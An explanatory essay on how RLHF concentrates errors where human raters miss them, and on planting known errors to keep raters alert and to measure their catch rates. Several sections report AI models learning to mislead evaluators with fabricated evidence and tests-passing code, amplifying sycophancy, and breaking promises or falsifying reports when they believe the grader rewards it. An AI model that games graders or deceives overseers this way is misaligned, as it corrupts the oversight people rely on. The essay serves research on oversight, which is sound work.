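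A reward model that can't detect errors still has to score wrong answers, and it will base those scores on whatever else it has learned to associate with approval. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which removes all information about quality. Even without a usable signal, then, a reward model scores answers systematically. It may consistently favor long answers, which helps a long, fluent wrong answer as much as a right one.

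The policy can also learn to give wrong answers even when their average reward is low. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies why trained models tend to agree with users' false beliefs, using the standard mathematical form of RLHF. In this form, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is large, a few wrong answers with very high rewards can dominate this calculation.

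For example, suppose 2% of a policy's answers are wrong. The reward model gives every right answer 0 and 99% of the wrong ones −1, but it gives the remaining 1% a score of 5 because it never learned to recognize them as wrong. The average wrong answer scores −0.94, so the reward model looks sound. With β at 0.5, training lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.5%. With β at 1, training raises it to 3.6%, and most of the errors are now ones the reward model fails to recognize.

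This example requires a reward model that overrates an error. A model that merely hasn't learned to detect the error may score it the same as a correct answer. Shapira and colleagues also show that the change in a behavior's frequency is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its current frequency. A bias toward a very rare error therefore has little effect at first in absolute terms. But if the reward gap stays the same, the error's frequency grows by about the same percentage in every round while it remains rare.

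These predictions come from theory and arithmetic. Nobody seems to have fitted a reward model to ratings of a nearly error-free policy and then measured how it scores the rare errors. In the closest experiment, Wu tested how well reward models choose among answers after some of their training labels are swapped. A model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the unswapped labels scored the selection. With half the labels swapped, the selected answers scored no better than randomly chosen ones.

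The score of the damaged reward model's chosen answer nevertheless kept rising as the model had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 8, whatever the scores measure. A developer who watches only the reward during training would see steady progress whether or not the reward model was damaged.

### Two rounds of training

Suppose a policy makes two kinds of error, and each round of training removes the share of each kind that raters catch. At first, visible errors appear in 5% of its answers, and raters catch 80% of them. Hidden errors appear in another 5%, and raters catch 10% of them.

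| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Hidden errors | 5% | 4.5% | 4.05% |
| All errors | 10% | 5.5% | 4.25% |
| Hidden share of errors | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| Average catch rate | 45% | 23% | 13% |
| Errors caught in 10,000 answers | 450 | 125 | 57 |

The policy now makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but the average catch rate has dropped from 45% to 13% because hardly any of the remaining errors are visible. The raters still catch 80% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones.

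This would easily mislead a developer who assumed that the raters still caught 45% of errors overall. With a 2% false alarm rate, the share of answers the raters approve rises from 93.7% to 97.5%. Rogan and Gladen's correction would then give an error rate of 1.1%, although the true rate is nearly four times as high.

The exact numbers assume that training removes errors in proportion to the catch rate. The formula that Shapira and colleagues use gives a similar result. With approval as the reward, training that cuts visible errors to a fifth of their original level, relative to right answers, leaves about 85% of the hidden ones. The example also assumes that the policy doesn't invent new kinds of error and that raters don't learn to spot the hidden ones.

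Egashira and colleagues observed the same process in an extreme form. When their automatic check accepted wrong answers that were close to the truth, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth training step. The check was a fixed rule, so fatigue and habit cannot explain the rise. It happened because the policy had come to make almost only errors that the check missed.

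An occasional perfect check could repair much of this. Using one at every tenth training step was mostly enough to get a stalled model improving again, although a model headed for collapse needed one at every second step. For tasks that only people can judge, the nearest equivalent would be a small supply of labels from experts with plenty of time.

### When the errors themselves become more convincing

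In the two-round example, hidden errors become a larger share of the remaining errors, but no single error gets harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training can also make individual errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

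In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

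The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained to imitate people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The table gives catch rates for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

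| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval rate (percentage points) | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the evaluators were approving more answers without good reason. After training on judgments of similar arguments, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

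Training made the models' errors harder to catch. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which had not been used in training. The usual explanations for a falling catch rate don't fit, since errors had not become rarer and the comparison used the same questions. Evaluators also used their full three minutes on both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

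As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make wrong answers persuasive.

The models were weak by today's standards, and the time limits were tight for a long passage or a difficult program, so people with more time would probably have caught more errors. It is also unclear how often a policy that is nearly always right would learn to defend its wrong answers, since both of these models were wrong often enough to have many chances to learn this.

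*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related pattern in how models phrase things. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a test set about shopping advice, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. Raters may like or overlook these faults of presentation even when the facts are easy to check.

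Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the argument to AI agents that do safety research. They expect training on human approval to concentrate the agents' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and say that continued training could make mistakes increasingly hard to spot. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use would expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an overly favorable safety assessment might lead to the release of a dangerous model before its mistakes are discovered.

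They argue this but do not measure it, and they acknowledge that many of the errors current models make in research are relatively easy to catch. Their argument is strongest where reviewers all tend to miss the same mistake, because their feedback then gives training no signal to correct it.

### Policies that respond to what the grader wants

A policy can drift toward errors that raters miss without representing the raters, because those errors earn approval. A more capable model might also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from ordinary behavior because, whenever the grader rewards proper work, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that is trying to do the task properly.

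Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

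One test compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke a promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

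Højmark and colleagues also tested coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

The graders in these experiments were automatic, and the versions tested were never meant for release. The study therefore does not show that models look for gaps in human raters' attention, but it makes that possibility more plausible. A model that can infer that a program will run only certain tests could perhaps also infer that a rater with three minutes will not look up a citation. The policy would then produce hidden errors only where it predicted that nobody would check, and ratings would not penalize them.

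### Telling harder errors from worse rating

The catch rate can fall because raters have changed, through habit, fatigue or a higher threshold for flagging errors. It can also fall because training has removed the easy errors or made the rest more convincing, in which case the developer needs raters with more expertise, more time or better tools.

Both causes reduce the number of flags, so a developer cannot distinguish them using the ratings alone. To tell them apart, the developer can repeatedly give raters known errors of fixed difficulty. In the two-round example, if the raters had not changed, they would catch 45% of a planted set with equal numbers of visible and hidden errors at every stage, even as their catch rate for the policy's own errors fell to 13%. If their catch rate for the planted errors fell to 30%, the raters would have changed as well.

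The developer also needs to estimate how many of the policy's errors raters miss, which requires experts to recheck a random sample of approved answers. To find out whether individual errors have become more convincing, the developer can repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison, using questions that both the old and new policies get wrong.

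## Planting known errors to keep raters alert

A developer can also change how raters behave by planting known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the rating stream. Seeds make errors more common in what raters see, so raters should need less evidence before they flag one. In experiments with X-rays, cell images and letters on a screen, adding known targets has usually helped people find more of the rare targets. It has often increased false alarms too, and it may do nothing for kinds of error that the seeds leave out. Nobody seems to have published a test with people who rate AI answers.

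### How seeds shift the criterion

Suppose a policy makes 2 errors in every 1,000 answers, and the developer adds 50 answers with known errors. Raters now see 52 errors in 1,050 answers, which raises the error rate from 0.2% to 5%. If they can't tell the planted answers from the policy's own, they have to apply the same criterion to both. A rater with d' = 2 who follows the formula for maximizing accuracy lowers the criterion from 3.11 to 1.48 and catches 32% of the policy's own errors, up from 1.8%.

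The table repeats the calculation for 10,000 real answers, 20 of which are wrong.

| Seeds added | Error rate raters see | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Real errors caught | False alarms on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.002% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 11% | 0.07% | 2 | 7 |
| 500 | 5% | 32% | 0.66% | 6 | 66 |
| 2,500 | 20% | 62% | 4.6% | 12 | 456 |
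| 10,000 | 50% | 84% | 16% | 17 | 1,588 |

With 500 seeds, raters flag about 72 real answers, and only 6 of those contain errors. An expert can recheck 72 answers in a day or so, whereas finding the same 6 errors by rereading all 10,000 answers would take far longer. Adding more seeds leads to a higher ratio of false alarms to errors caught. Going from 500 seeds to 2,500 catches another 6 errors but adds 390 false alarms.

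If p is the policy's error rate and t is the rate that the developer wants raters to see, the number of seeds needed per real answer is:

(t − p) / (1 − t)

A developer can plant enough known errors to hold the rate raters see at 5% while the policy improves. The developer needs no planted errors when the policy makes errors 5% of the time, and about 50 per 1,000 policy outputs when it makes them 0.2% of the time.

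Seeding has the same effect in the formula as penalizing misses more heavily. With 50 seeds per 1,000 answers, the odds that an answer is wrong are 26 times as high as before, so the rater's best criterion is the same as if a miss were penalized 26 times as heavily as a false alarm. Neither change makes errors easier to recognize. A rater with d' = 1 would still catch less than 1% of errors when 5% of the answers they see are wrong. Even if half of all answers were wrong, that rater would catch 69% of the errors and wrongly flag 31% of the correct answers. Seeds therefore help most with errors that raters can recognize but hesitate to flag.

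Real raters probably gain less than the table suggests. People tend to move their criterion only part of the way, so they start with a catch rate above 1.8% and have less to recover.

### Bursts, decoys and probes

The one remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 was to insert short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Participants searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays without feedback, and 2% of these contained a target. The researchers mixed in ten blocks of 40 X-rays in which half the images contained a target and participants got feedback. Participants missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. Their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the improvement came from a lower criterion.

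*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which describes this design, also reports that decoys worked in one case, where people found more of a rare tool when another tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the X-rays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%, so apparently a common decoy does not help if it is the wrong kind of object.

Later studies tried bursts on professionals who screen for cervical cancer and on airport baggage screeners. Both groups became more willing to report a target in the rare-target blocks that followed. They also became better at telling targets from non-targets, unlike the participants in 2007.

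It is unclear how long the effect of a burst lasts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts it at a few dozen displays, but Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found that it lasts longer. In Wolfe's study, 803 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images, judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. They worked in blocks of 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% showed cancer, with or without feedback.

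After a 50% block with feedback, people had a lower criterion in the next block. The shift was as large in the second half of that block as in the first, and it did not depend significantly on the delay between blocks, which could exceed a day. After a 20% block with feedback, people had a higher criterion. Blocks without feedback had little effect on the next block. The shifts were small to moderate (Cohen's d between 0.2 and 0.5), but they suggest that a short warm-up with frequent errors could influence a whole rating session. A training session full of correct answers could likewise make raters more reluctant to flag errors.

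Planted errors can also be scattered through the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. The researchers scattered 50 "probe" displays among these, each containing a T, and a red circle showed where it was after each probe. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when there were probes, and scattering the probes worked about as well as presenting them in a single burst. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

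A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students who were looking for either a T or an O. Probes raised the share of targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. With probes, the students looked in better places, and the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not inspect more shapes before giving up, and they were about as likely as before to look straight at a target and miss it.

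The probes may have helped without causing false alarms because people easily recognize a T once they look at it, so the main problem is where to look. Some errors in AI answers are similarly easy to recognize. A rater who checks the arithmetic will usually notice a wrong sum, and planted errors might prompt more raters to check. But a rater can't tell that a plausible claim about history is false just by looking at it.

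The most important limitation is that planting one kind of error may not help raters find another. Becker and colleagues varied how many of the probes contained each of two targets. The probes improved detection most for a target that appeared in all of them, a little for one that appeared in 20% of them, and not at all for one that never appeared. The researchers deliberately made the two targets look nothing alike, so planting one kind of error might still help raters find others that share some of its features. But a developer who plants only arithmetic mistakes has no good reason to expect raters to find more invented citations.

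### Replacing a second reader with seeds

In some breast-screening programs, two people read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether a single reader who also saw planted targets would do better for the same amount of work. Students looked for targets in visual noise, and 4% of the real images contained one. Under the new protocol, each real image had one initial reader instead of two. The researchers used the time saved to show extra images with known targets, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. They told the students that these images had been added and why.

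The first experiment used letters as targets. Students with seeds probably found more targets than pairs of students without seeds (odds of about 9 to 1), but they probably also raised more false alarms (6 to 1). The evidence that they had become more sensitive was weak (3 to 1).

The second experiment used blurry disks, which look more like tumors and are harder to distinguish from noise. Seeds probably increased detection again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign of greater sensitivity. The researchers decided against recommending a clinical trial.

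The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each, and the comparison was demanding because a second reader is also a remedy. The seeds shifted the students' criterion even though the students knew about them, so developers may be able to use seeding without deceiving raters.

### A field test with paid prizes

The second study by Epping and colleagues is the test closest to commercial labeling. They ran contests on DiagnosUs in which 290 people judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those. The other two thirds were the images to be labeled, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells.

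The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. For two groups, 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, the same share as in the images to be labeled. For the other two, 50% were. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was cancerous.

With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. With 50% feedback, they missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, so the two error rates were much closer together. Cancer was equally common among the images to be labeled in both conditions, so the feedback images must have caused the difference.

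They could have done so in two ways. First, participants in the 50% groups saw more cancer, in about 30% of all images compared with 20%. Second, only the feedback images counted toward the prizes, which ranged from $1 to $30, so the way to win was to use the criterion that suited an even mix of cancerous and healthy cells. The experiment does not separate the effect of participants' expectations from the effect of the prizes. A developer who wants the full effect may need to reward raters for their performance on the seeds.

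Whether the 50% feedback was better overall depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with misses. There were four healthy cells for every cancerous one, so raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds four times as many mistakes as lowering the miss rate by one point removes. With a policy that makes errors 0.2% of the time, it would add 499 times as many.

### Correcting probabilities after the fact

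Epping and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from labels that people had already given. Their method replaces a stated probability p with a corrected one, f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The numbers α and β come from the feedback images, whose answers are known. A larger α pushes probabilities away from 50%, and a larger β raises them all. For example, α = 3 and β = 2.8 would turn 36% into about 75% and 10% into about 2%.

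Applying the correction to each participant separately increased misses. With 20% feedback, the individual miss rate rose to about 58%, while the false alarm rate fell to about 3%. Accurate probabilities should produce roughly these rates. The original error rates correspond to a d' of about 1.5. At a prevalence of 20%, someone with that sensitivity who maximized accuracy would miss 57% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flag 5% of the healthy ones. The participants had been flagging more cells than was best for accuracy, and the correction removed that tendency.

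Averaging nine of the corrected judgments for each image helped little, and the miss rate stayed at around 55%. When Epping and colleagues applied the same formula again to the averages, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms still near 3%. Groups of nine who answered yes or no had missed 28% of the cancerous cells.

The second correction works because an average understates what several people know together. Suppose 20% of cells are cancerous and two people independently study a cell. If each correctly concludes that the probability of cancer is 40%, the average is 40%. But each person's evidence raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, and combining the evidence gives a probability of 64%. In one set of labels from the experiment, a cutoff of 50% would have labeled every image with an average between 29% and 43% healthy, but about 75% of them were cancerous.

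This is a better use of repeated labels than a majority vote, which can miss more errors than one rater does. But it needs nine judgments per item, which few developers would pay for on every answer. They might pay for it on answers that at least one rater found suspicious.

Extreme rarity can also make the corrected probabilities much too high. If half of the items used to fit the formula are wrong answers but only 0.2% of the policy's answers are, an answer that comes out as 99% likely to be wrong is really about 17% likely to be wrong. The developer can adjust for this by subtracting 6.2, the difference in log odds, from β. Hardly any answer will then exceed 50%, so it makes more sense to send everything above a low cutoff to an expert than to use 50% as the cutoff.

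The effects carried over to image classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on each set of labels and tested against the true answers. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for the labels themselves. In that condition, training on the twice-corrected probabilities produced the fewest misses. All the classifiers gave less accurate probabilities than the labels they had learned from, so the models still needed checking even after the labels were corrected.

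These were classifiers trained directly on labels, with no policy that could learn to exploit their mistakes. The 20% cancer rate was also far higher than a very good policy's error rate, and the researchers tested only two feedback rates. The results show that the mix of feedback items can change what raters do and what a model learns from them, but they don't show how large the change would be at a rate of 0.2%.

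### False feedback and appeals to conscience

A developer can make raters expect more errors without planting any. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), Schwark, Sandry and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. Participants then found more targets and raised more false alarms.

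*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested the idea again with mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. The researchers told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people miss 20%, regardless of how they were actually performing. Compared with people who got no feedback, this group missed fewer cancers, raised more false alarms and took longer before declaring a mammogram clear. Telling people that they were doing better than average made no difference.

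In a second experiment, the researchers told people that they were making too many errors of both kinds, hoping to reduce both. False alarms rose, and misses did not clearly change. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the result gives developers a reason to be cautious about criticizing raters for both kinds of error at once.

False feedback also seems bad for morale. People who were told they were doing badly rated their own effort at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 without feedback and 4.5 with praise, even though they had searched more carefully. Raters who talk to each other could also discover that they all got the same bad score. Seeds avoid this problem because the feedback on them is true.

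An honest appeal worked better in the same series of experiments. People who read an emotive passage about the importance of finding cancers missed fewer of them than people who read a neutral passage, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not mammograms. These effects were measured in single sessions, and an appeal may wear off over weeks of rating. Still, explaining to raters what happens when they miss a bad answer takes almost no effort.

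Changing what raters are asked is less promising. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the low-prevalence effect by having people choose, every time, the item that looked most like the target. When researchers in a later study asked whether the chosen item was the target, the effect returned. Making raters name the most doubtful claim in every answer might help them look in the right place, but they would still have to decide whether the claim was wrong.

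### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports have planted fake threats in X-ray images for years, using a method called *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns right afterward that the threat was not real. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who need more training.

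Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and outsiders cannot easily check how much the fake threats help because performance data are classified.

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After adjusting for how they had picked the images, the researchers found that 34% looked wrong. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

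Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might be looking for signs of a fake image instead of for weapons. If so, the 88% would overstate how many real weapons they catch. The seeds would also have less effect on the criterion, since people who can recognize a fake have no reason to expect more real threats. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, because screeners found two thirds of the images realistic.

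Errors planted in AI answers offer similar clues. If a developer changes one date in a correct answer, the new date may contradict the rest of the text. In a comparison, two answers that are identical except for one sentence would look like a test. More natural seeds could come from the policy's own past mistakes, which experts found when they rechecked approved answers. These are expensive to collect, but they include errors that ordinary raters missed.

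### How many seeds, and of what kinds

The main experiments used far more seeds than the 50 per 1,000 in the opening example.

| Experiment | Added items per 100 ordinary ones | Target rate in ordinary items | Target rate including added items | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2007, bursts | 40 | 2% | 16% | rose | rose |
| Becker and colleagues, first experiment, scattered probes | 20 | 10% | 25% | rose | no clear change |
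| *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* | 71 | 4% | 44% | probably rose | rose |
| Epping and colleagues, 50% feedback | 50 | 20% | 30% | rose | rose |

Planting five seeds per 100 answers would take much less work, but we can only guess that five would be enough. A developer could start at that rate, give some raters no seeds, and have experts recheck a sample of the answers each group approved. If the raters who saw seeds miss at least as many of the policy's own errors as the raters who didn't, the seeds are too few, too obvious or of the wrong kind.

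The more kinds of error the seeds cover, the less they help raters catch each kind. Suppose a policy makes one wrong date and one invented citation per 1,000 answers, and raters with d' = 2 keep a separate criterion for each kind of error. If all 50 seeds are wrong dates, raters will catch about 31% of the wrong dates but under 1% of the invented citations. With 25 seeds of each kind, they will catch about 20% of both. With ten kinds of error, the developer would need many more seeds or have to concentrate on the most harmful kinds.

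The right mix of planted errors also changes as the policy improves. Training removes the errors that raters catch, so seeds copied from an early policy will soon keep raters alert to mistakes that the current policy rarely makes.

### Whether to reveal the seeds

Planted errors are more effective when raters are told about each one after judging it, because otherwise they learn nothing from the ones they miss. A rater who catches 32% of 50 planted errors and isn't told about the rest knows of only 16, and may conclude that errors are much rarer than they are.

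Planted errors can help even without feedback. In the last experiment by Becker and colleagues, 38 students who got no feedback on the probes still found more of the target that appeared in 80% of the probes, but not more of the one that appeared in 20%. Students who got feedback found more of both. These students had found around 70% of the targets even without help, though, so they noticed most of the probes. Raters who miss most planted errors probably depend more on feedback.

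Feedback on every item tends to make people less willing to report targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues think bursts work because people get feedback only while targets are common and estimate the overall rate of targets from that. By the same logic, a developer should give feedback on planted errors and not on a long run of ordinary correct answers. Including some known correct answers would let raters learn when they are being too strict, but it would also undo part of the shift toward reporting errors.

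Raters who learn about every seed will eventually notice that almost all the errors are planted (50 out of 52 in the example with 50 seeds). They could start to see the job as a game of spotting tests, or resent it as a trap. But Becker and colleagues mention that baggage screeners found their work more engaging with projected threats. Telling raters from the start that some errors are planted, and why, seems the safest way to avoid distrust, and the breast-screening experiments suggest that seeding can still work when raters know about it.

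### Keeping seeds out of the training data

Seeds can do more harm than the errors they are meant to expose if they end up in the training data. With 500 seeds mixed into 10,000 real answers and a catch rate of 32%, raters approve about 340 seeds and only 14 of the policy's own errors. If the developer forgot to remove the seeds, the reward model's training data would contain 25 times as many wrong answers labeled as good than it would without them.

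The simplest protection is to give each seed an identifier that raters can't see, then delete all the seeds before training. The developer should also delete any edited copies and any comparisons that include a seed. Keeping the seeds can cause problems even if they are labeled correctly. If the seeds contain signs of editing, the reward model may learn to penalize those signs and still fail to recognize the errors.

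Deleting the seeds does not undo their effect on the other labels. In the same example, the 66 false alarms are ratings of real answers, so they stay in the data unless someone rechecks them. They may be worth tolerating if they are scattered at random, because the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate grows from about 2 percentage points to 31, and that gap determines how strongly training favors right answers. But if raters learn from the seeds to distrust a particular style, such as answers with many dates, the false alarms will be concentrated on that style and the policy will learn to avoid it.

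Epping and colleagues recommend using separate items to shape raters' behavior and to measure it. The feedback items can contain as many errors as it takes to keep raters alert, while the monitoring items should contain errors at their real rate. At a real rate of 0.2%, however, 1,000 monitoring items would contain only two errors, far too few to estimate a catch rate.

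## Using known answers to measure and pay raters

Once the policy's own errors are rare, a developer needs to plant errors to find out what share raters catch. Fifty planted errors give a rough catch rate and an estimate of how many real errors raters missed, but that estimate can easily be off by a factor of two if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Developers can also pay raters a bonus for getting known answers right, though in theory a pass-or-fail bonus improves only slowly as the developer adds checks. When a preference question has no right answer, asking it twice can show whether a rater is guessing, but not whether the rater overlooks errors.

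### How precisely seeds measure a catch rate

At an error rate of 0.2%, raters have to judge about 25,000 answers to see 50 of the policy's own errors, and an expert would have to check all 25,000 to find the errors the raters missed. If 50 of the 1,000 items a rater judges each week are seeds, the developer gets the same number of measurements in one week and already knows the answers.

Suppose the rater catches 30 of the 50 seeds, a catch rate of 60%. The standard error is:

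√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 46% to 74%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 370 seeds.

Fifty seeds are enough to detect a large drop in a rater's catch rate, but not a small one. If the rate falls from 60% to 30%, a developer who uses about 40 seeds before the drop and 40 after it will detect the change four times in five. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with the same reliability takes nearly 400 seeds before and 400 after, so the developer would have to pool results from several raters.

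Chance also makes individual raters hard to compare. If 20 raters all have a true catch rate of 60% and each sees 50 seeds, the highest score will typically be about 73% and the lowest about 47%. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorer would be dismissing someone as good as the other raters.

These catch rates apply only while raters keep seeing the same share of seeds, since seeds also make raters more alert.

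### Estimating how many real errors got through

Software engineers were using planted errors for this purpose by the early 1970s. Gerald Weinberg suggested in 1970 that planted bugs could train and motivate programmers, an idea borrowed from an air-defense system that showed radar operators artificial aircraft. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. The estimate assumes that people find real and planted errors at the same rate:

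real errors present = real errors found / catch rate on seeds

Suppose raters judge 10,000 answers with 50 seeded errors mixed in. They catch 30 of the seeded errors, or 60%, and find 12 real ones. Dividing 12 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 20 real errors, 8 of which the raters missed. Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% range of roughly 13 to 31.

Suppose raters catch 60% of the errors a developer plants as seeds, and also find 12 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the estimated total is 12 / 0.6 = 20, and they missed 8. If they catch real errors only half as often as seeds, the estimate becomes 12 / 0.3 = 40, and they missed 28. The raters' results are identical in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to choose between them.

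An expert also has to check the flagged answers to identify the 12 real errors. With a 2% false alarm rate, raters would flag about 200 correct answers as well, and dividing all 212 flags by 0.6 would give an estimate of 353 errors instead of 20. Checking 212 answers takes some work, but the estimate then doesn't depend on knowing the false alarm rate exactly. That dependence is the main weakness of Rogan and Gladen's correction.

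The estimate can be wrong even with realistic seeds if they come in the wrong proportions. After two rounds of training in the earlier example, the policy makes 425 errors, nearly all of them hidden, and raters catch about 57. If only half the seeds are hidden errors, raters catch 45% of the seeds, and the developer would estimate about 126 errors.

Estimating each kind separately solves this in principle: 16 / 0.8 + 40.5 / 0.1 = 425. In practice, raters would catch only two or three of 25 hidden seeds, so the estimate for hidden errors would be about 506 with two catches and 338 with three. The developer therefore needs the most seeds for the errors that raters are worst at catching.

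### Whether seeds are as hard to see as real errors

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used language models to insert contradictions into 257 published AI papers, producing 1,164 altered versions. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not flow from the neighboring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that such clues could make the contradictions easier to recognize than genuine errors.

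Where an error is planted also affects how hard it is to find. AI review systems found contradictions more often when they were closely connected to a paper's main claims. A developer who alters sentences at random will get a mix of glaring and trivial errors, and has no reason to expect that mix to match the policy's own errors.

Seeded errors can look natural and still be the wrong kinds of error. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 AI-written programs (83.7%) for students' work and found the artificial errors more plausible than the real ones. But the AI mostly made tidy mistakes of a few types, with 46% involving faulty conditions. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% of their programs fell into a catch-all category. Asking raters to guess which items are planted is therefore a useful test of how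 realistic the seeds look, but not of how hard they are to catch.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a score for detecting AI falsehoods depends on both the detector and the test set, partly because natural and synthetic errors differ. They study automatic detectors, but the same caution applies to scores for human raters.

A direct test would compare how often raters catch seeded errors and real ones. Experts would find real errors by checking a random sample of the policy's answers, including answers that raters had approved. New raters would then judge a mix of these errors and seeds. With 50 of each, the developer would probably detect a difference if raters caught 60% of the seeds and 30% of the real errors, but probably not if they caught 60% of the seeds and 50% of the real errors.

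Finding 50 real errors by random sampling still means checking about 25,000 answers. But the developer can give the same 50 to every rater, so it only has to do this search once per version of the policy. Errors that users report take less work to collect, but somebody has already noticed them, so they are probably easier to spot than average.

Seeds that are too easy may still be good enough to compare raters. Some of the weapons projected into airport X-rays look fake, but Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who do better on them also do better on a certification test.

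*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared human and AI reviewers on code with inserted bugs. The humans, contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT, spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, and the AI reviewers caught many more of the bugs. This is good evidence that the AI was better at finding inserted bugs, but the result would overstate its advantage on real bugs if the inserted ones had clues that are easier for a model to detect than for a person.

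### Paying raters for known answers

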